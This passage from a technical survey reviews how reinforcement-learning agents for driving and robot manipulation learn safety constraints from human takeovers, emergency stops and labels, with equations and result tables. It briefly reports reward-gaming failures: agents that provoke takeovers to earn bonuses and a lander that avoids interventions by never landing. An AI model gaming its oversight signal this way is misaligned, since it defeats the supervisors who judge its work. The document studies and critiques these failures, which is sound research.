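| Human driver | – | – | 0.16 | 0.98 |

HACO had about 60 times fewer violations in training than SAC-Lagrangian, mostly because it trained for far fewer steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had about 1.0 violations and SAC-Lagrangian had about 1.8. Learning from less driving is still an advantage if the agent has to train on real roads.

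Safer training also did not produce a safer final policy. Without the human, HACO's agent averaged 0.79 violations per episode, compared with 0.72 for SAC-Lagrangian. The standard deviations are 0.31 and 0.49, so the two are about equally unsafe, and both collide more than four times as often as the human driver. One likely reason is that the human ended dangerous situations early, so the agent had little experience of the states just before a collision when it began driving alone. SAC-Lagrangian, by contrast, learned from a cost function and well over a thousand collisions.

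HACO's agents also picked up the human's habits. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, and the agents drove slowly and yielded often at junctions. When the human stepped in less often and drove for longer each time, test success fell to 0.40.

After ten minutes of training in CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO succeeded in 35 percent of test episodes, the same rate as PPO after 500,000 training steps. HACO's policy had about 12 violations, compared with about 81 for PPO's. HACO can thus produce a safer policy than an algorithm whose reward covers only speed and progress, although it did not improve on one trained with a cost function.

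### Fixed values for accepted and rejected actions

HACO ranks the human's action above the agent's but does not limit how far apart their values may drift. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues first presented in 2023, uses fixed targets. For each step of a takeover, it minimises

[Q(s, human's action) − 1]² + [Q(s, agent's action) + 1]²

so the human's action gets a value near 1 and the rejected one a value near −1. As in HACO, a reward-free update spreads these values to other steps. With γ = 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state whose best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99, and an action ten steps earlier gets about 0.90.

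PVP has no separate intervention cost. A state where the human stepped in can still have a high value, because a good action exists there. But the agent has to choose that action itself to obtain the value, since its rejected action has a value of −1. PVP therefore teaches the agent how to leave a dangerous state more directly than how to avoid one.

Peng and colleagues made two further changes. They drew half of every training batch from takeovers, so that rare corrections weren't outnumbered by the growing amount of ordinary driving data. They also made the agent's actions deterministic, because people found it exhausting to supervise a car that jittered at random. When the researchers restored the randomness, the test success rate in CARLA fell from 0.73 to 0.20.

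In MetaDrive, PVP reached a test success rate of 0.86 after 40,000 steps, of which the human controlled 37 percent. Training involved about 77 violations. Without the update that spreads values between steps, the success rate was only 0.22. The finished policy had 0.90 violations per test episode, so PVP did not close the safety gap either. HACO's success rate was only 0.14 in this study, where people used a keyboard, compared with 0.83 in its own study. Survey participants also found PVP much less stressful to train, scoring it 4.7 out of 5 for low stress, compared with 2.3 for HACO.

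Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted PVP to physical robots and added an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the human's actions. A four-legged robot learned to follow a person, and a wheeled delivery robot learned to do the same and to drive along a corridor using colour and depth images. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes.

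The next table compares success rates in the corridor with those of behavioural cloning trained on about 2,000 steps of demonstrations. Each situation was tested in 20 trials.

| Situation | Behavioural cloning | PVP for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 25% | 100% |
| Stationary obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Person walking nearby | 45% | 90% |
| Person appearing suddenly | 60% | 100% |

This is impressive for 15 minutes of training from scratch. But a failure meant that the robot hit something or got stuck, so two failures in 20 encounters with a walking person would be too many for unsupervised use.

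### The traffic behind and the road ahead

A car that brakes hard to avoid a hazard can force every driver behind it to brake too. *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) keeps the reward-free learning from takeovers and adds a cost for disturbing the vehicles that follow. Its simulation predicts each following driver's acceleration from that driver's speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and the difference in speed between the two. The policy learns to reduce both takeovers and disturbance. Huang and colleagues report that it drove more safely and disturbed traffic less than conventional methods. The added cost is useful because a human watching the road ahead can hardly judge traffic several cars back.

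*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) addresses the shortage of experience just before a collision. Before the agent acts, a simple model predicts the path the car would take over the next ten steps (one second) if it repeated the proposed action. The human sees this path on the screen and, if the path ends in a crash or leaves the road, takes over for ten steps.

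Suppose the agent is driving straight at a traffic cone and the human steers left. The car never reaches the positions close to the cone, so ordinary imitation learns nothing about them. Predictive Preference Learning assumes that the human would also have preferred "left" to "straight on" at the next few predicted positions, and adds a comparison for each one. The policy then minimises

−log σ( β × [log π(human's action | s) − log π(agent's action | s)] )

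where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. This makes the human's action more probable relative to the agent's. A second term makes the policy imitate the human's actions at the states where the takeover actually happened.

The assumption becomes less accurate further ahead. A gentle turn that avoids the cone from 10 metres away may be useless at 2 metres. Cai and colleagues prove that the finished policy's shortfall in return, compared with the human's, grows at most in proportion to

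√(ε + δ_label) + δ_state

where ε is the remaining training error, δ_label measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and δ_state measures how far the states in the comparisons differ from those the agent visits. Looking further ahead reduces δ_state but increases δ_label. In MetaDrive, four steps worked best.

With real human supervisors and 10,000 training steps, the method reached a test success of 0.76, compared with 0.46 for PVP and 0.11 for HACO. Training took 12 minutes, and the human controlled 2,900 steps, compared with 4,900 for PVP. The older methods had less training here than in their original studies, so the result mainly shows that the new method learns faster. The comparison does not include violations by the finished policies, so it is unclear whether the predicted states made those policies safer. All the experiments were in simulation.

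### Robots that also learn from a task reward

In robot manipulation, the human often takes over to help the robot finish a task, not only to prevent accidents. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that combines takeovers with a task reward. A classifier trained on camera images gives the robot a reward when it completes the task and nothing otherwise.

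HIL-SERL keeps two stores of experience. One starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other collects experience during training. The robot's own steps go only into the second store, while the human's corrections go into both. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so the algorithm uses each correction more often than each of the robot's own steps. HIL-SERL does not penalise the robot for rejected actions or takeovers.

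Luo and colleagues warn against frequent long takeovers that end in success, because the algorithm counts the human's success as the robot's and overestimates how well the robot is doing. A more severe form of this problem leads agents to provoke takeovers. Short, specific corrections worked better.

The trained robots succeeded in every evaluation trial, on tasks that included inserting computer memory, assembling shelves and flipping an object in a pan. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, although fitting a timing belt took 6 hours. Policies trained to imitate the same amount of human data succeeded about half the time on average. These figures measure task completion, not safety. The system relied on the operator and a low-level controller with built-in limits for safety during training.

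*OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the task reward, but lets the influence of the human's choices vary from state to state. The algorithm estimates the value of the human's correction and subtracts the estimated value of the action the robot would choose now. If the difference is A, the target for the human's influence is the sigmoid σ(A), which is 0.5 when the two values are equal, 0.88 when A = 2 and 0.12 when A = −2. The policy moves towards the human's action and away from the rejected one in proportion to this influence, so a correction counts for less once the robot has found a better action.

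The researchers tested the method on a real Franka arm. The table shows how often the finished policies succeeded. SiLRI, another recent method, adjusts how closely the robot must imitate the human in each state.

| Method | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
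| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues suggest that HACO failed here because it was designed to learn driving without a reward. Human preferences and the task reward both mattered for OHP-RL. When Mo and colleagues trained it on the preferences alone, its success rate at pressing the bell fell from 100 to 34 percent.

In another experiment, the human only moved the arm away from danger, without guiding it towards completing the task. The success rate with the sandbag fell from 68 to 52 percent for OHP-RL and from 66 to 30 percent for SiLRI. Takeovers that only avoid danger can therefore be poor examples of how to do the task, especially for methods that rely on imitation.

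### What is left when the human leaves

In these methods, the human enforces the safety constraint during training. The trained policy has no explicit limit on the cost of a step, description of the safe set or filter that checks its actions. The Blocker can stay in place after training, but the human's protection ends when the human leaves. The policy still tends to act as the human did, but this did not reliably prevent collisions in the MetaDrive tests.

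*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It learns a "Human Action Fence" for each state. A neural network scores how close an action is to the ones people took in similar states. An action is inside the fence if its score is at least 90 percent of the score of a reference action, which the algorithm learns from successful human runs. Inside the fence, the policy can maximize value without imitating people. The algorithm assigns actions outside the fence a lower value than the reference action and pushes the policy back toward the fence.

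ReF-HIL succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of trials on five tasks with a real robot arm. The fence raised success at routing cables by 18 percentage points, but the robot did slightly better at assembling gears without it. As a safety constraint, the fence has two weaknesses. It can exclude harmless actions because nobody demonstrated them, and it shapes learning without blocking actions before execution.

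HG-DAgger came closer to a usable runtime check in 2018. It trains several copies of the policy and measures their disagreement, or "doubt". The average doubt at the most recent takeovers serves as a threshold for danger. In simulation, the finished policy had 12 times as many collisions per metre when started from states above this threshold as from states below it. Kelly and colleagues proposed handing control to a more cautious controller whenever doubt exceeds the threshold, but left this for future work.

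## How much do interventions reveal about what the human wants?

A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed the danger but hasn't shown a good way to avoid it. A car that imitates this correction learns to brake at the last moment instead of slowing down earlier. The takeover methods in the previous section learn mostly from what the human does after stepping in. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong et al., 2023) instead learns from the decision to step in, because people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well.

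### A penalty for each intervention

RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) uses no task reward and gives the agent a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for every other step. The agent carried out the penalised action, so the next state is known, unlike with the rejected actions that Peng and colleagues considered penalising. The human can also take over for a few steps, and the algorithm trains on those steps too, without assuming that they are good examples.

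In simulation, Luo and colleagues used artificial supervisors in which a value function determined when to intervene and a separate policy, sometimes a very poor one, supplied the corrections. The supervisor usually intervened when the value function rated the supervisor's action above the agent's by more than a margin δ. The table shows the scores on three tasks (turning a pen in a robotic hand, walking and hopping), where 100 is a reference expert's score.

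| Task | Supervisor's own score | HG-DAgger | RLIF, random interventions | RLIF, value-based interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 73 | 43 | 88 |
| Pen | about 10 | 29 | 28 | 64 |
| Walking | about 110 | 54 | 107 | 109 |
| Walking | about 20 | 12 | 19 | 103 |
| Hopping | about 110 | 80 | 94 | 109 |
| Hopping | about 15 | 25 | 75 | 108 |

RLIF learned to walk as well as the reference expert even when its supervisor could barely walk, while HG-DAgger did no better than that supervisor. Luo and colleagues report that RLIF's average advantage over the best DAgger variant was two to three times, but the averages in their results give 1.4 to 2.1. Random interventions contain no information about mistakes, yet RLIF scored 75 at hopping with them, so the timing of interventions cannot explain all of its success on that task.

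The supervisors who acted badly still judged well. When the researchers made the value function less accurate, the learned policies got worse. Their theory has the same dependence. It limits how far the learned policy's return can fall short of the best possible one:

shortfall ≤ min(judge's shortfall, corrector's shortfall) + δε/(1 − γ)

The judge is the policy behind the value function, and the corrector is the policy that supplies the corrections. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from those corrections. If the best possible return is 100, and the judge's policy would earn 95 and the corrector's would earn 20, then the first term is 5. In the corresponding bound for DAgger it is 80, because DAgger learns only from the corrections. The second term grows with δ, so a more tolerant supervisor gives a weaker guarantee.

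People do not have a separate value function, but the method also worked when a person supervised a real robot arm. After 20 minutes, the arm had learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in every trial. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95 percent of trials.

### From stops to permitted actions

RLIF works if avoiding interventions is enough to do the task. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions*, study the case where it isn't. Their supervisor has only an emergency stop, which ends the run without correcting the agent.

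Suppose a delivery robot has three states: a junction, a steep ramp and a corridor. On the ramp, the robot slides into a wall whatever it does, and the supervisor presses the button. In the corridor, it can deliver a parcel and return to the junction, drive in circles or drive into a door.

| State | Action | Does the supervisor press the button at once? | Can the robot take this action and still avoid every stop? |
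|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Turn left, onto the ramp | no | no |
| Junction | Turn right, into the corridor | no | yes |
| Junction | Wait | no | yes |
| Ramp | Brake | yes | no |
| Ramp | Accelerate | yes | no |
| Corridor | Deliver the parcel | no | yes |
| Corridor | Drive in circles | no | yes |
| Corridor | Drive into the door | yes | no |

The supervisor never presses the button when the robot turns left, but one step later a stop is inevitable. To avoid stops, the agent must therefore not turn left. Pronovost and colleagues call an action feasible in a state if some policy that never triggers a stop takes that action in that state. They prove that a policy avoids all stops exactly when it takes only feasible actions in every state it reaches. The agent can combine actions from different stop-free policies, because each feasible action leads only to states that have at least one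 feasible action.

Interventions thus define a state-wise constraint. The feasible actions resemble those that a shield allows inside its safe set, except that the supervisor presses a button instead of writing a specification. The Blocker described earlier learns only the third column of the table, and would let the robot turn left.

The proof assumes that at least one stop-free policy exists and that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action. As with the zero budgets in the first section, if the expected total number of stops is zero, a stop is ruled out at every step.

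### How informative is the supervisor?

The robot has two feasible actions at the junction and two in the corridor, so there are four possible policies if it always takes the same action in each place. Only one, turning right and delivering, gets any parcels to their destination. All four earn a reward of exactly 0 under RLIF, so the reward doesn't distinguish the useful policy from the others.

A stricter supervisor, who also stops the robot for waiting or driving in circles, would leave only the useful policy. Interventions are more informative when the policies that are never stopped differ less in how well they do the task. If the true returns of any two of these policies differ by at most ε, the agent can choose any of them and be within ε of the best. But Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever two or more different policies remain, whichever one the agent picks, another does better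 on some task.

They demonstrate the problem in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad. Their supervisor stops the agent only if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained with RLIF's objective learns to avoid interventions by staying away from the ground, so it never lands, but it would appear to perform very well if judged only by its interventions.

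### Staying close to a policy that already does something useful

Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy π₀, which might come from demonstrations or from training in a simulator. RIFT maximises the expected discounted sum of

−(probability of a stop) − ω × (KL divergence of π from π₀)

where ω sets how strongly the new policy must resemble the prior. With ω = 0, this is RLIF's objective.

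Suppose the prior policy in the corridor delivers with probability 0.6, drives in circles with probability 0.3 and hits the door with probability 0.1. If only this step mattered and ω were 0.1, the solution would multiply the probability of hitting the door by e⁻¹⁰ and rescale all three, giving about 0.67, 0.33 and 0.000005. RIFT thus nearly eliminates what the supervisor rejects and keeps the relative probabilities of everything else. If the prior made circles more likely than deliveries, the new policy would too.

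The paper guarantees that, for any positive ω, the best policy under this objective triggers strictly fewer stops than the prior, unless the prior already triggers as few as possible. With a fixed ω, the agent can still accept an occasional stop to stay close to the prior. The solution approaches a stop-free policy, the one closest to the prior, only as ω approaches zero.

The guarantee on task performance is weaker. If the logarithm of the prior's action probabilities matches the true reward to within ε on all feasible actions, the average reward per step falls short of the best by at most 2ε plus the logarithm of the number of actions. With three actions, that logarithm is already about 1.1. If the reward per step ranges from 0 to 1, the shortfall can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative even for a perfect match.

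#### Results with different supervisors

The experiments used programs as supervisors. The standard one had access to the true value of each action and intervened when an action's value was more than a threshold B below that of the best action. In Lunar Lander, B was 1 for highly informative supervision, 3 for medium and 5 for low. RIFT outperformed RLIF in Lunar Lander and on two simulated walking or running robots. Its advantage was largest when B was large and the prior policy was good.

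The next table shows how often the trained lander succeeded without supervision after learning from unreliable supervisors.

| Supervisor | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the rule | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Misses 99% of them | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Would stop 80% of good episodes by mistake | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Would stop 99% of them by mistake | 0.59 | 0.61 |

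RLIF's figures have margins of error of about 0.2, so the differences between its rows mean little. RIFT tolerates missed stops because bad steps still have a higher average penalty than good ones. If a supervisor misses 80 percent of bad steps, the average penalty for a bad step falls from 1 to 0.2, while good steps still have none. False alarms do more harm because they end good episodes early, so the agent sees little of what comes later. RIFT still succeeded 99 percent of the time when each stop came 64 steps late.

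These results make RIFT look better than it should, for two reasons. RLIF was tested as RIFT with ω = 0 and without the corrections that the original method usually has. The agents also trained for 2.5 million steps, which at ten decisions per second is about 69 hours of supervision, more than most people would provide.

The prior also has to contain information that the interventions don't. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed this with a prior trained only to avoid interventions. That prior already landed successfully almost half the time, and RIFT hardly improved it. With a better prior and a supervisor who objected even to descents as fast as the expert's, RIFT taught the lander to come down more slowly and sometimes circle back for a second attempt, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

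### Rewarding the correction instead

RLIF and RIFT penalise the step before an intervention. Q-OIL instead rewards the steps under human control, in addition to the ordinary task reward.

Teegavarapu and colleagues based this design on recorded interventions from eight people. The corrections were often poor. On average, a correcting action left the robot with 3.2 times as many steps to the goal as the best action would have, compared with 1.9 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. In 30 percent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of cases, depending on the participant. People also sometimes had a different solution in mind, such as grasping an object from the other side.

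Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as suggestions about where to explore. However, a bonus for human control could teach the agent to provoke takeovers, as it did in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment. With a bonus of 0.1 per step and γ = 0.99, an ordinary critic would credit the action that triggers a 20-step takeover with about 1.8 in later bonuses, more than the reward of 1 for completing the task.

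Q-OIL avoids this by training two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone. The optimistic critic adds the bonus to the current step's reward but uses the task critic to estimate all later rewards. The bonus therefore raises the value of an action during a takeover by 0.1 without raising the value of the mistake that led to the takeover. The policy is trained mainly on the optimistic critic's estimates and slightly on imitating the corrections. Bonuses become rarer as the human takes over less often.

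With four people supervising simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than five other approaches, including RLIF, which failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available. The researchers also used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two real robot arms. The model put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 percent of trials, compared with none for the best alternative. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 percent of trials, compared with 30 percent, though each method had only ten trials at this task.

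RLIF's failure here is consistent with its earlier success, because its simulated supervisor reacted to single bad actions, whereas these people mostly reacted to stalled progress. Q-OIL also had a task reward to learn from, and RLIF did not. When Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated supervisors who react to stalled progress, six algorithms ranked in the same order as with real people. Simulated supervisors who react to single bad actions did not reproduce that ranking. The standard supervisor in the RIFT experiments also reacts to single bad actions.

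### Modelling when people step in

MILE, the method that also learns from the absence of interventions, uses an explicit formula for the person's decision:

P(intervention) = Φ( value of the person's own action − value expected from the robot − c )

Here c is the effort of intervening, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If c = 2 and the person's action is better by 3, as it might be with the glass jar in the earlier example, the probability of intervening is Φ(3 − 2) = 0.84. With the plastic jar, the action might be better by only 1, and the probability would be Φ(1 − 2) = 0.16.

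Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks with this formula. One is the robot's new policy, which is also used to predict what the person would do, and the other predicts what the person expects the robot to do. The formula links the two, so the policy also learns from steps where the person doesn't intervene. A real robot arm learned to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole with 80 percent success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. The competing imitation methods hardly improved.

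In simulation, MILE was also best or tied for best on all four tasks, but the artificial supervisors intervened according to MILE's own formula. A study with ten people is better evidence for the formula, which predicted their interventions more accurately than an ordinary neural network did.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026, in work with Tesca Fitzgerald) also looks at the run-up to an intervention. The data are 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method turns each correction into two kinds of comparison and trains a value function on each. The first assumes that things got a little worse with every moment before the intervention, since the person eventually lost patience. The second assumes that the corrected movement was better than the one the robot had planned, and compares the two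 at 30 matching points.

Comparisons from after the intervention were best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the others. A model that combined both did well at each task, including with people not in the training data, and significantly outperformed an adaptation of MILE. Wang has not yet used these values to control a robot, so it is unclear whether they would lead to better behaviour.

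### What does it mean when nobody intervenes?

Suppose a robot arm drifts towards the wrong shelf for five seconds before a person stops it. Each method infers something different from the lack of intervention during the fourth second.

| Method | How it treats the fourth second |
|---|---|
| RLIF | No penalty at the time, but some blame later, because the drift led to an intervention |
| RIFT | The same, with the prior policy deciding between actions that lead to no stop |
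| MILE | Evidence that the robot was not much worse than the person would have been |
| Q-OIL | No evidence either way; only the task reward counts |
| Temporal preferences | Worse than the third second and better than the fifth |

MILE's interpretation is the hardest to reconcile with the recordings of real people. If people wait to see whether the robot recovers, the fourth second was already bad and the person had not acted yet. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their formula uses only the current state and leaves out such waiting. Wang found direct evidence that the order of events matters. Shuffling the estimated values of the moments before an intervention worsened predictions of its timing for five of the six models, including the adaptation of MILE.

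The assumption that the value falls steadily is also questionable, because a robot may do well for a while before it makes a mistake. Wang tested a version in which the value first rises and then falls, but it predicted interventions less accurately. However, all 876 recordings end in a correction, so they cannot show what people think of a run they never interrupt.

An agent trained for millions of steps can learn which actions lead to stops even if the supervisor misses most of those actions. A person who watches a real robot for a few thousand steps intervenes in only a minority of them, so how the agent interprets the remaining steps matters much more. The most dangerous error is to treat a lack of intervention as approval. In one of the Lunar Lander experiments, the supervisor reacted only to the craft's horizontal movement. It never objected to a hard landing, and some of the agents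 trained with RIFT crashed into the ground.

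## How are constraints learned from labels, comparisons and demonstrations?

The agent in the last Lunar Lander experiment could not tell whether the evaluator approved or was not paying attention. This confusion is less likely when an evaluator reviews recordings afterwards, because each reviewed recording gets an explicit label. But one label often covers hundreds of steps, so to learn a state-wise constraint the algorithm has to work out which steps were unsafe.

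### One label for many steps

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proposes Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), an algorithm that has access to the reward but not to the cost function. The agent runs its current policy, an evaluator reviews some of the recorded episodes, and a classifier learns from the evaluator's labels which states and actions are unsafe. The algorithm then improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, using the learned costs, and repeats the cycle.

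The evaluator watches a whole episode and then labels it in segments, which can be as short as one step or as long as the episode. A segment is unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. Chirra and colleagues chose this rule because they expected people to apply it more consistently than a count of unsafe states or a general impression.

An obvious way to learn from such labels is to multiply the safety probabilities of individual steps, but this fails for long segments. The classifier gives each step a probability of being safe, the product is the probability that the whole segment is safe, and training adjusts the classifier until the products match the labels. If an untrained classifier gives every step a probability of 0.5, a 500-step episode gets a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and the training updates vanish or explode.

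In RLSF, every state in a segment simply inherits the segment's label, even though many of these labels are wrong. With enough training, the classifier's output for a state and action approaches

share safe = appearances in safe segments / appearances in all segments

The learned cost is 1 if this share is below one half and 0 otherwise. Here is how that works for three situations on a road.

| Situation | In safe segments | In unsafe segments | Share safe | Learned verdict | Truth |
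|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | safe | safe |
| Approach to a blind bend | 5 | 15 | 0.25 | unsafe | safe |
| Wrong side of the road | 0 | 12 | 0 | unsafe | unsafe |

The approach to the bend is wrongly classified as unsafe because an unsafe state usually followed soon after. An unsafe state can't be misclassified as safe here, because every segment that contains it is unsafe, so its share of safe segments is always 0. The learned cost is therefore never lower than the true cost, and a policy that keeps the learned total within the budget also keeps the true total within it.

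This guarantee assumes that the labelled recordings include every state and action, that the labels are correct, and that the classifier is perfectly trained. For anything missing from the recordings, the share is undefined, and the neural network's estimate can be wrong in either direction. Occasional missed dangers do little harm. If the evaluator misses one unsafe segment in five, an unsafe state still has a share of only about 0.2. But if the evaluator misses a particular danger more than half the time, the classifier learns to classify it as safe.

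The excess caution can be useful. A car that is 10 metres from a wall and moving at 20 m/s has not yet violated a constraint, but if the segments are long enough, this state appears only in segments that end in a crash. RLSF then classifies the state as unsafe, which is correct if the car must stay in the safe set. The paper's analysis counts this classification as an error because the true cost is zero until the collision.

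A learned cost that is too high can also persist, because the policy avoids the state and stops collecting the recordings that might show it is safe. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this loop, along with forgetting, explains why policies became too cautious when the algorithm kept feedback from only about two rounds. If the learned cost of a dangerous state is too low, the policy goes there before the evaluator's labels correct the mistake, so RLSF does not provide safety during training.

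### Where one label per episode was enough

A scripted evaluator that read the true cost function supplied all the labels in the experiments. The table compares RLSF, averaged over six runs, with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true cost. In the Circle tasks, a robot must circle between two boundaries. The swimmer must not pass a certain line, and the cheetah and the walker have a speed limit. In Goal and Push, the robot must avoid obstacles. The violation figures are percentages of steps in the first five rows and average costs per episode in the others.

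| Task | One label covers | Episodes shown | RLSF reward, relative to known cost | Violations, RLSF | Violations, known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | the episode | 890 | 80% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Car Circle | the episode | 1,063 | 65% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Blocked Swimmer | the episode | 647 | 71% | 0.01% | 3.9% |
| HalfCheetah | the episode | 4,113 | 76% | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| Walker2d | the episode | 4,170 | 94% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
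| Point Goal (limit 40) | one step | 7,892 | 94% | 35 | 34 |
| Car Goal (limit 40) | one step | 3,867 | 89% | 41 | 42 |
| Point Push (limit 35) | one step | 6,409 | 45% | 31 | 26 |

The first five tasks had a budget of zero, which amounts to a state-wise constraint. With a single label per episode, RLSF came close to meeting this constraint, and it had fewer violations than the agent with access to the true cost on four of the five tasks. Two alternatives that imitate good episodes and avoid bad ones received a label for every episode but still violated the constraint on 11 and 35 percent of steps in Point Circle.

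The Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step. Their obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so a label for the whole episode gives little indication of which of its 1,000 steps were unsafe. A set of simulated driving tasks also needed labels for single steps, because the untrained policy drove so badly that every long segment would have been labeled unsafe, and identical labels can't be used to learn which driving is safe.

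The script could label single steps without effort, but a person would have to label 7.9 million of them for Point Goal, which took 7,892 episodes of 1,000 steps. At a tenth of a second per label, the pace that Xu and colleagues recorded for their puck task, this would take nine days without a break. RLSF doesn't yet save the evaluator much work in the tasks with obstacles, which are the closest to real robotics.

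A learned cost function can be reused to train a different robot without new feedback. Chirra and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with costs learned on the Point robot, which can only turn and move forwards or backwards. These costs left out measurements of the robot's own body. In the Circle task, the four-legged robot violated the constraint on 0.18 percent of steps, compared with 0.63 percent when it trained with the true cost, but it also earned about a quarter less reward.

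### Showing the evaluator only what is new

RLSF also limits how many episodes the evaluator has to watch by showing only those that contain at least a set number of new states. It assigns each state a short binary code, which similar states usually share, and treats a state as new if its code has not appeared in any episode the evaluator has seen. The classifier should be most likely to be wrong about situations it has never encountered, and Chirra and colleagues confirmed that it was less accurate on the episodes selected this way.

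This rule doesn't require the number of questions to be set in advance. An untrained agent keeps reaching new states, which triggers many questions, and the questions become rare as its behaviour settles. In one comparison, with only three runs per method, the rule led to about 1,950 questions. It produced better policies than rules with a budget of 2,000 questions that picked episodes at random or chose those where the classifier was least certain.

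The rule's weakness is that it measures how familiar a situation is, not whether its label is correct. The blind bend in the example above has the wrong label, but it triggers no more questions after 20 appearances because it is then familiar.

### Stops and answers about single actions

When a supervisor stops the agent, the stop also marks behaviour as dangerous, but the danger itself may lie several steps ahead. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model this with the formula

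P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected discounted future cost)

where α and the discount factor γ describe how cautious the supervisor is. Suppose the agent is about to hit a hazard with a cost of 1 in five steps. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the expected discounted cost is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, and the probability of a stop at this moment is 0.28. One step before the hazard, it is 0.55. A more far-sighted supervisor with γ = 0.98 would stop the agent with probability 0.60 when the hazard is still five steps away.

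The learner applies the formula in reverse, starting with many possible cost functions and giving more weight to those that would make the observed stops likely. Runs without a stop also count as evidence, but only weakly, because at any given moment the supervisor with γ = 0.8 has a 72 percent chance of not intervening even when an accident five steps ahead is certain. The learner therefore avoids the error of treating a lack of intervention as approval.

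In a Safety Gym task with five hazards, an agent that learned from 100 rounds of simulated feedback collected about five times as much reward as the best agent without feedback. The simulated supervisor followed the same formula that the learner assumed, so this result shows only that the inference works when the formula is right. Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers when they would stop the agent in recorded episodes. In three of the four episodes they present, the median human answer was close to the model's prediction for at least one of several values of γ. This is encouraging, but the matching value could differ from one episode to the next, which makes a match easier.

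*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) lets the algorithm ask an expert whether a particular action is safe in a particular state, so the agent doesn't have to get into danger before it can learn, as it does with stops and labelled recordings. The algorithm, SABRE, looks for regions where it is still uncertain about safety and asks only about those, which keeps the number of questions within a provable limit. Under certain technical assumptions, it never takes an unsafe action during training and very probably learns a nearly optimal safe policy.

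In *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) also use yes-or-no answers, and they allow for random, unknown dynamics. Their algorithm estimates safety with a generalised linear model, in which the probability of the answer "safe" depends on a weighted sum of features. It takes only actions estimated to be safe with high confidence, and it accounts for how each action affects safety later in the episode. With high probability, the agent takes only safe actions throughout each episode.

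These two methods meet the state-wise constraint much more directly than RLSF, but their guarantees depend on assumptions that complex tasks may not satisfy. In 2024, Chirra and colleagues noted that nobody had yet adapted SABRE to complex environments.

### Which of these two was safer?

An evaluator can also compare two episodes and say which was safer. The usual way to turn such answers into costs is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the episodes have total costs C₁ and C₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

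P(first preferred) = σ(C₂ − C₁)

where σ is the sigmoid function used earlier. Costs of 2 and 5 give σ(3) = 0.95, and so do costs of 102 and 105. Comparisons alone therefore don't show where the limit is. Methods of this kind also ask whether each episode was safe and treat the answer as a comparison with an imaginary episode exactly at the limit. If that episode has a cost of 0, the probability that the person calls an episode with cost C safe is σ(−C).

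Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this model underestimates danger. It ranks episodes well, but a constraint on the expected total cost depends on the size of each cost. The learned costs tend to be distributed symmetrically, whereas the true costs usually have a long tail, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is often badly placed and hits more.

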